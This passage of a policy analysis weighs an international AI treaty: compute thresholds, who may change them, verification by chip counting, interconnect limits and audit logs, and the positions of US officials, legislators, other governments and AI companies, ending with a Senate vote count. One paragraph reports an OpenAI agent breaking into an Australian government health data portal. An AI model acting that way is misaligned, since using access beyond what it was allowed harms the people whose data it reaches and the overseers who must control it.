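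*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) suggests a milder rule for offensive military uses of AI that could harm civilians. A government would confirm only that it had reviewed an operation and judged it proportionate, without revealing its evidence. The paper concedes that a government could escape this duty by never making the finding that triggers it. Requiring governments to give reasons for using an exclusion, an idea the paper credits to Canada, would make this evasion easier to see. The Havana Charter's rule on business secrets would have done the same for cartels.

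Finally, AI thresholds go out of date quickly. The IAEA has for decades used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb. But better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in 2029. Sixteen chips, few enough to stay off the register, could then train it in nine days. The draft tries to slow this progress by restricting research on algorithms, and that restriction would add a dispute about scientific freedom to the ratification debate.

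### Who could change the thresholds

If thresholds go out of date this quickly, they will need regular updates, and treaty amendments that every member had to ratify would take too long. Scher and colleagues would let the agency's director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other members.

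Legislators would have to consider how much of their own power this gives away. Suppose the Senate approved a duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP, and the president's representative on the council later agreed to lower the threshold to 10²¹. Sixteen chips can complete a run of that size in less than a day, so many more researchers would need permission to work, without the Senate having voted on the change. The American veto lets the president block changes that foreign governments want, but it gives the Senate no way to block a change the president accepts.

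American courts might not enforce a change to the agency's threshold made after the United States joined the treaty. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled on decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States joined. It held that American courts could not enforce these decisions as law unless Congress acted, and noted that the opposite view would raise serious constitutional problems. Congress could write the agency's threshold into a statute "as amended from time to time", but opponents would probably challenge this in court as an improper delegation of legislative power. If Congress instead had to vote on each change, the United States could fall behind on its obligations.

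Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can update the computing threshold, but Parliament or the Council has three months to object. Congress could not copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law. Congress could still require the president to notify its committees and wait, say, 60 days before agreeing to a change.

Negotiators could also write limits on the agency's powers into the treaty, as they did in the 1974 oil agreement. An AI treaty could, for example, let the agency set the reporting threshold anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but require new ratification before it could go outside that range or demand a new kind of information. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a framework with annexes that governments would negotiate.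 Legislators should ask whether they would vote on changes to those annexes, because the annexes may contain the most intrusive terms.

Someone must also have the authority to relax the rules. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting a panel of experts decide when AI has become safe enough to relax the limits, but warns that governments may see this as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. He recommends that the limits apply for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggests four months' notice. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and would also make a departing country disable its large chip clusters or hand them over, so its withdrawal terms would do little to reassure senators who worry about delegation.

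### Showing compliance while revealing less

Better technology could reduce how much inspectors need to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options and concludes that most would need years of research. Governments could start the simplest one immediately by having inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This would show where the chips are but not what they are being used for.

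The most promising way to learn more without reading any code is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. A treaty could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables, and the company's code and weights would stay private. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. The limit would work less well if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips, which several research groups are trying to do.

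Another method resembles a financial audit. A data centre logs its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of the tasks to check the log. Suppose that 1,000 chips run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the log accounts for 700,000. The missing 20,000 are too few for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 280,000, but enough for seven runs of 10²² FLOP. An operator could also spread the larger run over 14 months by leaving 20,000 chip-hours out of the log each month, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. The main obstacle is that inspectors need somewhere to repeat the tasks, and neither side would send its code to a computer that the other might have tampered with. Governments would have to build a data centre that both trusted.

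Devices attached to the chips could do some of this checking automatically. In one design, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case monitors a chip and reports only whether the chip is following the rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected it to take another two to five years to develop ones that could resist a hostile government.

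Secure chips could also help with safety tests. Nvidia already sells chips with a protected mode that could let a tester examine a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. But a well-funded intelligence agency might break this protection, and researchers still disagree about which tests reliably show that a model is safe.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes instead that governments use only AI agents designed to refuse instructions that would break a treaty. This might reduce the need to inspect how a government uses AI. But other countries would still have to check that the government was not secretly running other agents, and the method would not reveal the size of a training run.

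Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Legislators may find this less reassuring than negotiators do, because a treaty in the next few years would then depend on the inspectors whom companies and armed forces least want to admit. Officials may also promise less intrusive technology and then fail to deliver it, as the European Parliament found after approving the SWIFT agreement. It would be safer to begin with declarations and incident reports, and to allow continuous monitoring only after an independent test of the technology and a second vote. The IAEA also began with narrow powers, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

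### Likely objections and possible safeguards

| Duty | Likely objection | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Reports could lead to lawsuits or help attackers | List the events that count, keep first reports confidential, and bar their use in lawsuits |
| Declaration of computing capacity | Locations help an enemy, and totals reveal a company's share | Publish only ranges, and restrict exact locations to a few vetted staff |
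| Test results | Details show how to misuse a model | Send the agency only the result, and keep questions and answers with the national regulator |
| Advance report of training runs | Code and data would give away the company's methods, and approval could cause delay | Report only size, date and purpose, set a higher threshold, and treat silence as approval after a fixed period |
| Continuous monitoring of chips | Inspectors could see weights, customers' data or military work | Limit connections between chips instead of reading code, and keep weights on site |
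| Challenge inspection | Foreigners could enter private premises on weak evidence | Have national officials obtain a warrant and escort inspectors, and cap the number of visits |
| Agency power to change thresholds | Legislators would lose control of a duty they had approved | Fix a range in the treaty, give legislatures notice, and let emergency changes expire |

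## Where governments, legislators and companies stand on AI

Researchers wrote these draft agreements, and neither the United States nor China has adopted one. But in the autumn of 2026 AI safety came up at the UN General Assembly, at two US–China summits and in letters from dozens of members of Congress, so many of the people who would decide on a treaty have now taken a public position. Most spoke about limiting AI or talking to China, and few said what information their country should hand over or who should receive it.

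### The Trump administration

On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. He said the government would watch AI through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that month he had called AI's threat to human survival a "hoax", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

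Three days after the speech, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with a small agreement on this subject. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House fact sheet calls "super intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI) and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear that he did not want to share much more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

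The administration therefore opposes an international agency but accepts a mild form of incident notification between two governments. How much either side will learn from the channel depends on details that the leaders did not announce. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. A stolen model or an AI-assisted hack could count as an incident.

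US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent instead emphasised an agreement on military AI. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. A government can make that promise without disclosing how its armed forces use AI.

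At home, Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. In early December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to form the teams and hire the auditors.

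Under the accord, engineers pass information to their own company's board. The accord does not require sharing it with a regulator or another country, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It could still make a later law requiring companies to submit safety test results easier to comply with, because companies that already keep audited records of their tests would have less to prepare.

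### Members of Congress

Support for an agreement with China comes mostly from Democrats. On 23 September, before the Washington summit, 17 senators, including Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump. They asked for common rules on testing advanced models and urged him to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also wanted "technological verification" of any agreement, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Such verification requires each country to disclose some information, but the excerpts the committee published do not specify whether American companies would have to open their data centres or report their training runs. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia has also called for an AI treaty.

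In the House, 29 Democrats asked for something closer to a duty to share information. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) describes their letter of 18 September, which proposed a standing channel for the US and Chinese governments to use in an emergency and "to report anomalous events". Reporting anomalous events goes further than a hotline, because a government would have to report strange behaviour by a model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

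Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have gone furthest, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their bill would give regulators full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Casar also wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. If Congress passed such a law, an American regulator would already have most of the information that even the MIRI draft would require, though Congress would still have to decide how much of it could be sent abroad.

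Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a Californian elected as a Republican in 2024, have tried to settle that question in advance. Their bill seeks verified safeguards with China but bans the sharing of proprietary and security-sensitive information. The ban would reassure companies and rule out any duty to hand over code, training data or model weights. But officials could read it to cover the size of a planned training run, which a company may regard as proprietary, and the location of a large data centre, which the Pentagon may regard as sensitive. If they did, American negotiators could offer very little in return for China's declarations. A list of what officials may share, such as chip counts within a range, would leave less room for dispute than a ban on two broad categories.

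Republican opinion is harder to determine. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky doubts that China would follow if the United States limited itself, according to MeriTalk. But among other Republicans, Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-sponsored a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and Jay Obernolte of California joined a Democrat in proposing independent audits of AI companies. Both bills deal with American regulators, so neither shows what its Republican sponsor thinks of an international agency.

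### Other governments and the United Nations

In the same week, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, took the opposite position to Trump's and called for binding safety measures on advanced AI and an institution that could "enable verification". That phrase could mean that the institution would inspect data centres itself or only help governments check on one another. The United States and China, the states with the most to declare, did not sign. They have not joined the treaty banning landmines either.

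France organised the next attempt, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to share alerts is close to an incident notification duty, but it is not legally binding.

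UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that the countries leading in AI "must share information on emerging safety risks", according to Xinhua. He compared the talks he wanted between the United States and China to those between the United States and the Soviet Union. On 23 November he called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is enough to agree on principles but probably too short to negotiate a treaty with inspections, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade.

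China's leaders speak more warmly of international cooperation than Trump does. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In July Xi said that no single country should dominate AI, and at the White House in September he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). None of these statements commits China to declaring training runs or admitting inspectors, and a country that believes it is behind has other reasons to favor cooperation, including access to its rivals' technology. Trump claimed before the summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi's public remarks do not support that claim, though they do not call for inspections.

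There is more agreement on incidents than on anything else. The House Democrats, the signatories of the Paris Call, Guterres and the Trump administration all want some exchange of warnings, though they disagree about who should take part and whether it should be binding.

### What AI companies have offered to share

Several leading developers now say they want international rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed. Eleven days later, Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called fears about AI overblown.

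On disclosure, the companies have made more specific promises to private evaluators than to governments. NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other organisations, and it can remove confidential information from what they publish.

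These arrangements resemble managed access under the nuclear treaties because a visitor may see more than she may pass on. They suggest that outsiders can examine a frontier model and still protect confidential information. But the companies chose these evaluators and agreed to the scope of their work. A company would have much less control over an international inspector, and some of the governments employing or supervising that inspector might have AI companies of their own.

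Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of the two, only the Paris Call involves telling people in other countries about incidents, so Google and Meta have promised less on that point than the other three companies. Neither text commits companies to give an international agency their weights, source code or plans for future training runs.

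Amodei's essay gives AI companies a practical reason to support global rules, beyond the good publicity of backing a treaty they do not expect to happen. He argues that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom in safety. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that do not, whereas an agreement that bound its rivals, including the Chinese ones, would protect it. This is the closest parallel in AI to the lost export sales that persuaded chemical companies to support their treaty. But the protection depends on limits that rivals obey. A treaty that only required reports would burden companies with disclosure and give them little of that protection.

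### The sceptics' case and the replies

Trump's main argument is that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead. He put its lead over China at a year or more and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The argument is strongest against a cap on training, which would stop the leader first. It is weaker against a duty to report, because a company can report and keep training, but it does apply to reports detailed enough to help a country that is behind catch up.

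Casar answers the point about restraint by arguing that Chinese developers train their models partly on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. This may be true for a while, but it assumes that China could not make progress on its own, an assumption that would become less safe the longer a pause lasted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution observes in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, a narrowing lead might make it harder to persuade Republicans to support an agreement, even though Americans would then have more reason to want to know what China was doing.

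Sceptics who might accept a treaty in principle worry about espionage. Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and a senator who believes this will not want an international agency with Chinese staff to hold a list of American data centres. Supporters can propose less reporting, as Liccardo and Kiley do, or keeping sensitive material in its country of origin. Neither would remove the risk entirely. Realistically, though, that risk should be compared with the spying that goes on without a treaty, and large data centres are already visible from space.

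Verification is supposed to answer Guthrie's doubt about whether China would keep its side of a bargain. In a speech quoted in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Sanders points to the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. That treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5, shows that bitter rivals can accept each other's inspectors. But those inspectors were counting missiles, and engineers have only partly built the "technological verification" of AI that some supporters promise senators.

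The sovereignty objection concerns who makes the rules, not what a rival might learn. Guterres's reply, that governments with the greatest AI capabilities also have the greatest responsibilities, is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the UN should have no say. The House Democrats make the more practical point that people can misuse a model far from where its developers trained it. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September. Australians had no say over the model and no right to be told promptly when it entered their government's systems. A senator who values sovereignty might see the appeal of a notification duty if a Chinese agent broke into an American portal.

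An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid much of the sovereignty objection, and the incident channel shows that Trump can accept such an agreement. But other countries would learn only what the two governments chose to tell them.

### Counting votes in the Senate

None of these statements is a promise to vote for a treaty. The 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate, but some might reject the terms he brought back. Supporters can use the results of the November 2026 midterm elections to work out how many votes they would have to find. From 3 January 2027, Democrats and the independents who vote with them will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Democrats will also hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

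| Step, with every member voting | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 11 |
| Ending Senate debate on implementing legislation | 60 | 4 |
| Passing that legislation in the House | 218 | 0 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Eleven Republicans are a quarter of the party's senators. Past treaty votes give a rough idea of whether that is a lot. The next table takes the share of voting Republicans who supported each earlier treaty and applies it to the new Senate, assuming that every Democrat votes in favour.

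| Treaty | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total votes in the new Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 39 | 15 | 71 |
| Disability rights convention, 2012 | 8 of 46 | 8 | 64 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 |

An AI treaty would pass with as much Republican support as New START had, but fail with only as much as the disability convention had. The second outcome is probably more realistic if a Democrat negotiates the treaty, because nearly all the Republicans who voted for earlier treaties have left the Senate. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) lists Maine among the seats that changed hands. Its senator, Susan Collins, was one of the 13 Republicans who supported New START, and after her departure only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska remains from that group. Some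 Democrats might also vote no. The party's new senators include some from Texas, Kansas and Mississippi, where opponents could easily attack a vote to admit Chinese inspectors. Each Democrat who voted no would have to be offset by an additional Republican voting yes.

The most persuasive Republican endorser would be a hawk with access to intelligence. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who has chaired the Intelligence Committee since 2025, is one, but he tried to cut funds for the test ban organisation and would probably demand a great deal in return for his support. Josh Hawley of Missouri is a more likely candidate. He is hostile to China, and in 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for evaluation. He has therefore accepted that companies should reveal secrets to their own government, though a treaty would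 also require the government to give information to an international agency. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was listed as a speaker at a September conference on the dangers of AI, along with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. That is weak evidence that she would support a treaty, and she may not be in the Senate to vote on one because she ran for governor in 2026.

None of these politicians could tell colleagues how much a company would lose by reporting. Amodei or Altman could explain that better, but a senator might suspect either of wanting rules that his smaller competitors could not afford. A statement from Google or Meta, which have promised less, would be more persuasive.

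Control of the Senate also gives Democrats the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, so a hostile chairman is unlikely to hold a treaty back as Jesse Helms did. Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, will decide what reaches the floor. He promised bills on "costs, chaos, corruption" (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*), and an AI treaty would have to compete with those for time.

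None of this matters unless a president signs a treaty and sends it to the Senate. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump's statements support that prediction better than the seat count does. If Trump changed his mind, the Senate would probably have the votes to approve a treaty. Many Democrats have already asked him for an agreement, and Republicans would find it hard to accuse him of being soft on China or fond of the UN. If he does not, the seat count will be out of date by the time his successor takes office, because this Senate's term ends 17 days earlier, on 3 January 2029.
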